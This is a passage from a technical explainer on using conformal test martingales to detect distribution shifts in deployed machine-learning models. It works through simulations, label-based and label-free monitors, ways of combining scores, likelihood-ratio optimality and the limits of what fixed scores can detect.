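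A bettor can also be slow to detect a shift because she lost money betting before it happened. Liu and colleagues measured the detection delay of Shaer and colleagues' method and found that it grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 unchanged examples. Their version spreads the starting money over bets that begin at different times, much as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas do, and its delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift. After 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged examples, it detected shifts two to five times faster than the earlier methods. During any such delay, the operator sees a quiet monitor, just as if nothing had changed.

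### Five simulated streams

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated harmful shifts that a martingale can miss. They used the two-class problem and the label-based score described earlier, with a model whose error rate rises with the share of class 1. The bettor averages the bets ε p^(ε−1) over every ε between 0 and 1. They ran the martingale 50 times on each of five streams. The error rates in the table follow from their Gaussian formulas. At launch, class 1 makes up 25 per cent of the data and the error rate is 13 per cent.

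| Share of class 1 in the stream | Error rate, start to end | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 75% throughout | 26% | The martingales did not grow |
| 25% for 100 examples, then 75% | 13% to 26% | A small fraction of runs |
| 10% to 45%, in steps of 5 points every 75 examples | 9% to 18% | Little power |
| 50% to 85%, in steps of 5 points every 75 examples | 19% to 29% | Little power |
| 10% to 90%, in steps of 20 points every 150 examples | 9% to 30% | Consistent detection |

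All of these shifts have visible effects. In the first stream, the model makes errors at twice the rate it did at launch, starting from the first example. Because the shift happened before monitoring began, the p-values are exactly uniform.

In the second stream, the visible part of the shift is about 0.066 nats, but the record holds only 100 old scores. Even if a bettor knew both distributions and started afresh at the change, her wealth would typically level off at about 200, and she would need about 500 examples to reach 100. The simulated bettor knew neither distribution. A rough calculation suggests that her wealth would hardly rise above its starting value in a typical run, so the alarms were probably due to chance.

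Podkopaev and Ramdas conclude that conformal martingales do worse than their own method when a sharp shift comes early. The comparison is uneven, because their method started with 1,000 labelled examples from the old distribution and the martingale had at most 100. If the martingale also started with those 1,000 examples, the best bettor would need about 80 examples after the shift to reach a wealth of 100, and the simulated bettor would need roughly 600 to 700. The first two streams are therefore good evidence that a martingale needs data from before the shift, but weaker evidence that a martingale with enough of that data would still do worse.

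The two slow drifts are more troubling. Podkopaev and Ramdas call the drift in the share of class 1 from 10 to 45 per cent benign, because the error rate ends only about 5 points above its launch value of 13 per cent, roughly the rise they chose to tolerate. They call the drift from 50 to 85 per cent harmful, because the error rate ends 16 points above its launch value. The martingales behaved similarly on both, because each drift moves the share of class 1 by 35 points and raises the error rate by about 9 points. A martingale measures change from the start of its own stream, so it cannot compare the current error rate with the rate at launch.

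Each batch of 75 examples joins the record before the next step, which dilutes the evidence in both drifts. In the harmful drift, class 1 already made up half of the first batch, so part of the shift came before monitoring. A longer stream at the final mixture would help only for a while, and the operator still could not tell which drift had happened.

### Monitoring the error rate itself

The operator can avoid some of these problems by testing the model's loss directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas let the operator choose a bounded loss, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. A labelled sample from before deployment gives an upper confidence bound on the old average loss. During deployment, the method computes a lower confidence bound on the average loss so far, which remains valid however often the operator checks it. The method raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the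 upper bound by more than a tolerance. In their simulations, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated error rate, and the tolerance was 5 points.

This monitor ignores shifts that do little harm. When it was tested on corrupted images of digits, only one corruption, moving the digit to another position, consistently raised a small network's error rate enough to matter. To a human eye, that corruption looks like the mildest of them. On photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently reduced the coverage of the prediction sets by more than the tolerance.

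A test that tracks the average error rate over the whole deployment is also subject to dilution, because earlier examples offset a recent rise in errors. Suppose the error rate is 13 per cent for 10,000 examples and then jumps to 26 per cent. The average needs about 6,000 further examples to rise by 5 points, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This shortens the delay, but like CUSUM it guarantees only the average time until a false alarm.

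Detection also depends on the choice of loss. The epidemic left the clinic's total error rate at 15.9 per cent, so a monitor of total errors would not raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow mistakes on each class to have different weights. If a missed illness counted five times as much as a false positive, the clinic's average loss per patient would rise from 0.22 to 0.73, and a monitor of that loss would detect the change.

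True labels are often too expensive to collect for every example. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many guessed by a second model. Suppose the guessed labels imply an error rate of 8 per cent on 1,000 unlabelled examples. On 50 examples with true labels, the guessed labels imply 6 per cent but the real rate is 14 per cent. The method adds this 8-point gap to the first figure and estimates 16 per cent. A hyperparameter controls how much weight the guessed labels receive.

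Because every batch contains some true labels, the estimate is unbiased and the bound on false alarms holds however bad the second model is. A poor second model makes the estimate noisier and can delay an alarm. Zhang and colleagues point out that monitors without any labels need assumptions about how well the model's probabilities match reality, and that operators can hardly verify those assumptions.

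Even with labels, the absence of an alarm from a risk monitor means only that the evidence of harm is not yet strong. An upper confidence bound on the current error rate supports a positive claim, such as "the error rate is at most 18 per cent". A conformal martingale cannot support such a claim, because it measures evidence of change, not performance.

### Monitoring without labels

A monitor without labels can't detect a label flip that leaves the inputs unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such a monitor also can't match its alarms perfectly to harm when only the inputs change and each input keeps its correct label. Accuracy then changes only by the net probability that moves into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong on a region that contains 10 per cent of inputs. A shift that moves another 10 per cent of inputs into this region doubles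 the error rate, while a shift of the same size between two regions where the model is right doesn't affect accuracy. The monitor reacts to both shifts, and without labels it has no information about where the mistakes are.

They tested their detector on 14 datasets and called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. On six of the seven harmful shifts, the better of its two versions raised an alarm at least 99 per cent of the time. On a benign shift in hospital readmission data, both versions raised an alarm at least 92 per cent of the time, even though the model's accuracy had risen by 2.3 points. They say the method does not cover pure label shift or concept shift.

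This result still allows a label-free statistic to detect many losses of accuracy, but such a statistic isn't guaranteed to detect them all or to avoid raising an alarm when accuracy is unaffected.

### Ignoring covariate shift on purpose

WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, gives past examples more weight if their inputs have become more common and less weight if they have become rarer. If only the distribution of inputs has changed and the weights are right, new scores look ordinary beside the reweighted old ones. The martingale therefore stays quiet after a mild covariate shift, even one that changes the score distribution, so a quiet one doesn't show that the inputs are unchanged.

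The same weights can reveal some shifts that an ordinary martingale misses. High measurements become common after the clinic's epidemic, so the weighting counts past patients with high measurements more heavily. Many of those patients were healthy, and the model was wrong about them. With exact weights, the expected error rate on new patients is therefore 36 per cent. The true rate is still 16 per cent, so the new scores look too good, and a suitable betting strategy could make the martingale grow. The weighted martingale can detect this shift because the inputs changed and the labels no longer follow their old relation to the inputs.

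If the input distribution doesn't change, WATCH's weights stay equal and it loses its advantage. The Gaussian shift that reversed the relation between x and y didn't change the distribution of x, so WATCH would be as quiet as any other martingale with the same score.

### A model that learns from what the monitor sees

Some deployed models keep adjusting themselves, and the natural signal to monitor is the error they already learn from. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this arrangement in forecasting. Three frozen models each predicted 96 steps ahead on five public streams, including weather, traffic and electricity use. A small adapter corrected the forecasts as true values arrived, and a conformal martingale ran on the adapter's errors.

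The first problem was false alarms. Forecasts issued one step apart share 95 of their 96 target values, so their errors are strongly dependent. In a simulation with no shift and exactly correct scoring, the standard martingale crossed its threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh targets, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when consecutive forecasts shared targets. On the real streams it crossed in all 180 runs. If the data had been exchangeable, the expected number would have been at most about 9. Using only every 96th score greatly reduced the alarms.

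A monitor can also stay quiet because the model has adapted to the shift. Han and colleagues introduced a sustained change and ran an e-detector, a method that keeps starting new bets, on the errors of frozen models and of adapted ones. Within 960 steps it raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen models' errors and in none of 45 on the adapted models' errors. The adapter had adjusted to the change within one forecast horizon, while the frozen models' scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their normal level. The e-detector is not a conformal martingale, and dependence undermines its guarantee too, but the same mechanism would affect any monitor of the adapted errors.

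In this case the score distribution returns to roughly its old form because the model has changed to fit the new data. A quiet martingale may therefore be good news about the forecasts, but it doesn't show that the data distribution is unchanged or that the adapter is worth having. With the kind of feedback available in real deployments, the adapter did worse than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons. An operator who wants to detect changes in the data should also monitor the frozen model's errors.

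### Two claims in print

Shaer and colleagues' preprint tests a hypothesis about the scores only, although its abstract describes a test for "arbitrary distribution shifts". They justify this by observing that any shift in the scores implies a shift in the data, which is true for a fixed score. A test for arbitrary shifts would also need any shift in the data to imply a shift in the scores, and this fails for almost every score in use. The test also misses some shifts in the scores themselves, because its betting function, like the Simple Jumper, misses a change in their spread that leaves their average percentile at one half.

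The abstract of *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, the version published at the machine learning conference ICML, no longer contains the word "arbitrary". Liu and colleagues are more careful still and promise short delays under "detectable alternatives". Described fully, the method detects changes in the distribution of a chosen score that move its average percentile by more than the uncertainty in the reference set.

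The plain-language summary of the ICML version claims instead that the method lets developers "catch degrading performance early". The method itself gives early warning that the score has changed. That will sometimes catch degrading performance, but scores and performance can change separately, so the claim would need evidence that the score and the error rate change together for the model and shifts in question.

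### How to report a quiet monitor

If a martingale has raised no alarm, its bets have produced no strong evidence that the distribution of this score has changed since the first example. The data may still have changed, and the model may be less accurate than it was at launch. Very low wealth is not stronger evidence of stability, because a wealth of 10^−17 may mean only that the bettor has been losing bets for a long time.

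Because Ville's inequality limits only false alarms, the operator needs other evidence that the monitor would have detected a change. She can get some by replaying old data, adding a known shift after a record of the same length, and counting the examples until the alarm. A report on a quiet monitor should then state:

- the score, and whether it is fixed or retrained;
- whether the score uses true labels, and how many examples had them;
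- which data came first, and whether they date from before deployment;
- the highest wealth so far and the alarm threshold;
- the size of shift that raised an alarm in a replay, and how long it took;
- the shifts that the score cannot detect, with any other checks that cover them.

For the clinic, such a report might read: "The monitor ranks one minus the probability that the model gave to the confirmed diagnosis. It began with 2,000 patients from the trial and has since scored 12,000 more, all with confirmed diagnoses. Its wealth has never exceeded 6, and the alarm threshold is 100. In a replay where the error rate rose from 16 to 26 per cent, the monitor raised an alarm after 400 patients. It cannot detect a change in how common the illness is, because the model is equally accurate for ill and healthy patients. We therefore count confirmed cases separately each week."

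## What extra scores and learned scores recover

An operator who knows which shifts her score cannot detect can add another score that detects some of them. Doing so may require true labels, a higher alarm threshold or a longer wait, and some shifts will always remain undetectable.

### Betting on the labels and within them

In the clinic's epidemic, the class frequencies swapped and the score distribution stayed the same. In the X-ray example, patients with and without a fracture exchanged score distributions. Vovk's note *Testing for concept shift online* describes a martingale for each kind of change.

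A label martingale uses a score that depends only on the label, such as 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. After a long record in which 10 per cent of patients were ill, the p-values of ill patients fall between 0 and 0.1. During the epidemic, 90 per cent of all p-values fall in that range. The best betting function equals 9 below 0.1 and 1/9 above it.

A label-conditional martingale ranks each score only among earlier examples with the same label. In the hospital, a score of 0.7 used to occur in 2 per cent of fracture patients and now occurs in 18 per cent, so their p-values fall in the lowest 2 per cent nine times as often as before. The table shows how many patients a bettor with a long record of old data and knowledge of the best bets would typically need to reach a wealth of 100.

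| Change | Ordinary martingale | Label martingale | Label-conditional martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ill patients rises from 10 to 90% | Invisible | 3 patients | Invisible |
| Two groups exchange score distributions | Invisible | Invisible | 11 patients |

Neither of the two new martingales detects a change within a class if the scores of that class stay the same. For example, neither would detect hip fractures replacing wrist fractures if the two received the same scores.

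Label-conditional p-values are independent and uniform whenever the examples within each class are exchangeable, whatever the order of the labels. Vovk gives the example of a handwritten letter in English. The text is far from exchangeable, because "u" nearly always follows "q", but the instances of "a" may well be exchangeable among themselves. Since the result holds for any sequence of labels, the bettor may look at the label before she bets. In the hospital, the fracture patients' p-values move down and the other patients' move up, so a bettor who pooled them would need about 30 patients instead of 11. In other cases the two movements could cancel completely.

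If the whole stream is exchangeable, the label p-values and the label-conditional p-values are all independent and uniform, provided that each set uses its own random numbers θ and the score does not depend on the order of the data so far. The operator can then multiply the two wealths, and the product is still a martingale.

Vovk tried this on the postal digits. The label-conditional martingale began to climb only in the last 2,007 images, which came from the original test set, and finished near 10^10. The label martingale finished above the ordinary conformal martingale, which had passed 10^18, so a change in the mix of digits could account for all the evidence the ordinary martingale found. The product finished far higher still. Vovk admits to some data snooping, because he chose the betting parameters for their performance on these digits. He also used the same random seed for both streams,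 which breaks the condition on θ, though he reports that the seed had little effect.

When only one kind of change occurs, the martingale for the other kind keeps losing wealth, which lowers the product. The operator may average the two wealths instead. The average is always at least half the larger wealth, but it grows more slowly than the product if both kinds of change occur.

The label-conditional method also has less power on rare classes. If the stream has contained only 400 examples of a class, and a shift within that class has a visible part of 0.01 nats, the best bettor's log-wealth in a typical run never exceeds 4 nats, which is less than the 4.6 she needs to multiply her starting capital by 100. The method also needs the true label of every example and a finite list of labels, so it does not apply directly to numerical forecasts.

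The choice of label score matters too. Vovk scores each label by the average score of its class. In the clinic, both classes have the same average in the long run, so which class ranks higher would depend on chance. A fixed numbering of the labels would be safer.

### A distance that exposes the Gaussian line

Hallberg Szabadváry suggests the Mahalanobis distance as a second score for the forecaster whose data moved along the regression line. It measures how far a point lies from the centre of the old data, in standard deviations and adjusted for the correlation. About one old point in 10,000 has a distance above 4.3. The new centre, (20, 10), has a distance of 20, so nearly every new point would get an extremely small p-value.

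This score also fails to detect some shifts, and the forecaster's own score can fail to detect the same ones. Suppose every point with a negative x moves to its mirror image on the other side of the centre, so that (−1, 0.3) becomes (1, −0.3). The distance from the centre and the size of the forecast error stay the same, so both scores are unchanged for every example, although x is now always positive. A bettor who bet on the sign of x would double her wealth with each example and pass 100 at the seventh.

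### Three ways to use several scores

Hallberg Szabadváry discusses three ways to use several scores at once. The simplest is to monitor their weighted average. In the Gaussian example, a blend of the predictive density and a score based on the Mahalanobis distance detects the move to (20, 10). Blending produces a single stream of p-values, so the alarm threshold stays the same. However, a blend can miss a change that each score would detect separately, because if one score rises by as much as another falls, their average keeps the same distribution.

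Separate martingales avoid that cancellation, but each one adds its own chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate among them, so with k martingales the threshold for each rises from 1/α to k/α. Hallberg Szabadváry warns that this makes subtle changes harder to detect. The loss is modest for a few scores. At α = 0.01, the log-wealth needed for an alarm rises from 4.6 to 5.3 nats with two martingales, and to 6.9 with ten. The wait for an alarm grows in the same proportion, by 15 and 50 per cent.

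Averaging the wealths needs care, although it looks less conservative than the Bonferroni correction. Each martingale is a fair game for someone who sees only its own p-values, but someone who sees both streams may know more. Suppose two scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and the data distribution never changes. If the scores rank the first two examples in opposite orders, those examples probably have nearly equal scores. A third example then falls between them on the second score with probability 0.13, instead of the usual 0.33. An observer of both streams can therefore predict something about the next p-value even when there is no shift.

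The moment when the average crosses the threshold depends on both streams, so Ville's inequality does not cover it. A cruder bound still holds, because if the average of two wealths reaches 100, at least one of them has reached 100, and the probability of that is at most 2 per cent. To lower this bound to 1 per cent, the operator would have to raise the threshold for the average to 200, which is no better than the Bonferroni correction. Choe and Ramdas study how to transfer and combine evidence of this kind in *Combining evidence across filtrations* (2026). A filtration is the record of what an observer knows at each step. The difficulty does not arise when two martingales bet on the same p-values. It does not arise with Vovk's two streams either, because their p-values are jointly independent.

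The third option is to test the p-values of several scores jointly. Under exchangeability each p-value is uniform, but the p-values are not jointly uniform, because their joint distribution depends on how the scores are related. The bettor doesn't know that relation in advance, so she doesn't know which odds are fair. Hallberg Szabadváry leaves such tests to future research and points to work by Boström (2025).

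### Two unchanged streams and a changed relation

A joint test of several scores can detect changes that separate tests miss. Suppose two scores each have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation changes from 0.9 to −0.9. If the examples are independent, each score yields independent uniform p-values throughout, so neither martingale can detect the change, with or without a correction. But an example with a high value of one score usually had a high value of the other before the change, and usually has a low value afterward.

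The change shows up in the difference between the two scores, whose variance rises from 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2 to 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. About 65 per cent of the new differences lie outside the range that held 95 per cent of the old ones. If the operator uses the size of the difference as a score, that score captures 7.5 of the 8.5 nats by which the pair of scores has shifted, so she would normally get an alarm within a few examples.

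The average of the scores also changes. Its variance falls from 0.95 to 0.05, so its p-values cluster around one half. The Simple Jumper would gain nothing from this because its bets are linear in p.

The difference, in turn, is unaffected by any change that moves both scores by the same amount, though the separate martingales would detect it. An operator could keep adding combinations, but they all depend on the original scores, so no method that uses only those scores can detect a shift that preserves their joint distribution, as the mirror images did. Even ten continuous scores cannot distinguish all images of 784 pixels.

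### The best score for one known change

Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove in their conformal Neyman-Pearson lemma that the likelihood ratio is the best score if the operator knows which change to expect. In the classical lemma, the likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test between two known distributions. The conformal version assumes that the examples are independent, that an unknown number come from the old distribution and the rest from the new one, and that the test may use only the rank of the newest score.

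A case with four examples shows why no other score can do better than the likelihood ratio. Suppose only the newest example comes from the new distribution, and the likelihood ratios of the four are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4.5. If we see these values without their order, the probability that each belongs to the newest example is proportional to its ratio, which gives 6, 12.5, 25 and 56 per cent. A test with a false-alarm rate of 25 per cent may pick one of the four and raise an alarm if that one is the newest. Picking the example with the highest ratio succeeds 56 per cent of the time, and the next-best choice succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If some earlier examples have also changed, the probabilities are no longer exactly proportional to the ratios, but a higher ratio still means a higher probability, so the same ranking is still the best.

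The lemma covers only the change for which the operator built the score. Suppose the data are pairs of independent standard normal numbers, and she expects the mean of the first to rise by 1. The likelihood ratio is e^(x − 1/2), where x is the first number, so the score ranks examples by x alone. If the mean of the second number rises instead, whether by 1 or by 100, the distribution of x does not change, and a martingale that uses this score cannot detect the shift.

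The problem grows with the number of measurements. Suppose 100 measurements are independent and standard normal, and the mean vector moves by three standard deviations in some direction. The divergence is 4.5 nats whatever the direction. The table compares a likelihood-ratio score built for a shift in the first measurement with the distance from the old mean, which assumes no direction.

| Direction of the shift | Visible to the likelihood-ratio score | Visible to the distance |
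|---|---|---|
| Along the first measurement | 4.5 nats | 0.2 nats |
| Random, on average | 0.045 nats | 0.2 nats |
| At right angles to the first measurement | 0 | 0.2 nats |

A bettor who guesses the change correctly needs only one or two examples to detect it. She needs about 100 with a score of 0.045 nats, and about 22 with the distance from the old mean, whichever direction the data shift. The distance is the better choice for an operator who doesn't know what will change, but it misses any change that only rotates the data about the old mean.

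An analyst who already has all the data can estimate the likelihood ratio from the observations on either side of each candidate date. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 1,000 normal values whose mean rose from −1 to 1 after the 400th. Their 95 per cent confidence set for the date of the change ran from 359 to 435 with the exact likelihood ratio, and from 324 to 424 with densities estimated from the data. They also built scores from classifiers trained in advance, dividing the probability the classifier assigns to the most common class before the candidate date by the probability it assigns to the most common class after it.

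*Conformal changepoint localization* describes a variant that avoids repeated fitting by learning the score from, say, the odd-numbered examples and testing the even-numbered ones. This takes less computation but leaves less data for each task. All these methods use data from both sides of the change retrospectively. A monitor has no data from after the change until the change has happened, so it must learn while it bets.

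### Learning a score from earlier ranks

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's construction starts with a fixed base score and its ordinary ranks, then learns a score during monitoring.

1. Divide the stream into short blocks whose lengths are set in advance.
2. At the end of each block, make a histogram of the ranks in that block, as fractions between 0 and 1.
3. During the next block, reorder the possible ranks so that those where the histogram was tall come out highest.
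4. Bet that the reordered ranks will be high.

Suppose the variance of the scores has grown from 1 to 4. The new ranks then crowd towards both ends, so the histogram is tall there and the reordering moves both ends to the top. A bettor whose bets all favour high ranks can now profit from this change, which she could not do without the reordering. She uses a fixed list of increasing betting functions and starts a new bet at every step, as with an ordinary score.

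The reordering preserves the false-alarm guarantee. In exchangeable data, the next rank is equally likely to take any position, whatever the earlier ranks were, and this remains true after any rearrangement fixed before the rank arrives. The histogram must depend only on earlier ranks, because a score that learns freely from the raw data can produce false alarms.

If a stream changes after T examples, and D is the divergence of the new distribution from the old, the procedure raises an alarm after about (log T)/D further examples. For the version that controls the average wait for a false alarm, the logarithm of that wait replaces log T. No valid detector can do better to first order for late changes. With D = 0.69 nats and a million examples before the change, the delay is about 20 examples.

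Bhattacharyya and Ramdas state this delay for any pair of distributions "with positive finite KL divergence". If that divergence is measured between the distributions of the data themselves, the result also requires a base score that loses no information about the shift. The original and reordered ranks can each be computed from the other, so reordering cannot restore what the base score discarded. If the base score were constant, for example, every rank would be a random number both before and after reordering. Their optimality theorem therefore uses a one-to-one base score, such as one that interleaves decimal digits.

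### What the guarantee requires

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent. It also requires a finite divergence, which excludes shifts where the new distribution can produce something that was impossible under the old one. Such shifts are often easy to detect.

The delay formula also assumes a late change. It becomes accurate as T grows, but how large T must be depends on the pair of distributions. The earlier impossibility result for a fixed T still applies. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also show that no valid detector can be certain to detect an individual shift that occurs at a fixed time if everything the new distribution produces was also possible under the old one. The delay formula and the impossibility result are compatible because any given shift becomes detectable with a long enough old record, but no single length is enough for all shifts.

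The procedure also needs enough data to learn from, and the published version needs far too much to be practical. After a million examples, a block contains four ranks. The histogram has a single bin until the stream reaches e^256 examples, or about 10^111. With one bin, all positions tie, so the ranks keep their original order and the procedure learns nothing. In the version that controls the average wait for a false alarm, a second bin appears only if that wait is set to at least 10^111 examples.

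On any real stream, the procedure as written is an ordinary conformal test that bets on high ranks of the base score. An operator could choose longer blocks and more bins without losing the false-alarm guarantee, because any reordering based on earlier ranks is valid, but the theorem about the delay would no longer apply. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use fixed scores in all their simulations and state that they do not test the learned construction.

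In their earlier paper on locating changes, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas report another score that can be computed from data, with power that approaches that of the exact likelihood ratio. That result is also asymptotic, with the amounts of data before and after the change growing together.

### Is the blindness in the score or in the method?

Every fixed score that gives different examples the same value makes some shifts undetectable, and nearly all scores in use do this. Adding more such scores, or learning from their ranks, shrinks the set of undetectable shifts but does not eliminate it. This limit comes from the scores, not from conformal testing itself. Ranking the scores loses no information in the long run, and a one-to-one score loses none before the ranking, so with such a score every change in independent data eventually becomes detectable if it comes late enough.

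A monitor that uses a one-to-one score can need a fine histogram to detect a change. Suppose two independent numbers are each uniform between 0 and 1, and the score interleaves their binary digits, starting with the first number's. After the change, each number is still uniform, so a monitor of either one alone would find nothing, but both now always lie in the same half of the interval. The first two digits of the score therefore always match, and the new scores fall only in the lowest and highest quarters. A histogram with two bins shows no change, because half the scores still lie in each half. A histogram with four bins shows the change clearly, and a bettor using it could double her wealth with every example.

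With 784 independent numbers, one for each pixel of a small image, the same relation between the first and the last would appear only at the 784th binary digit, and a histogram would need 2^784 (about 10^236) equal bins to show it. Interleaving the digits in a different order would bring those two pixels together but push others apart, so the operator would again have to guess in advance which relation might change. If she suspects a particular pair, the difference between the two pixels is a far better score than the interleaved digits.
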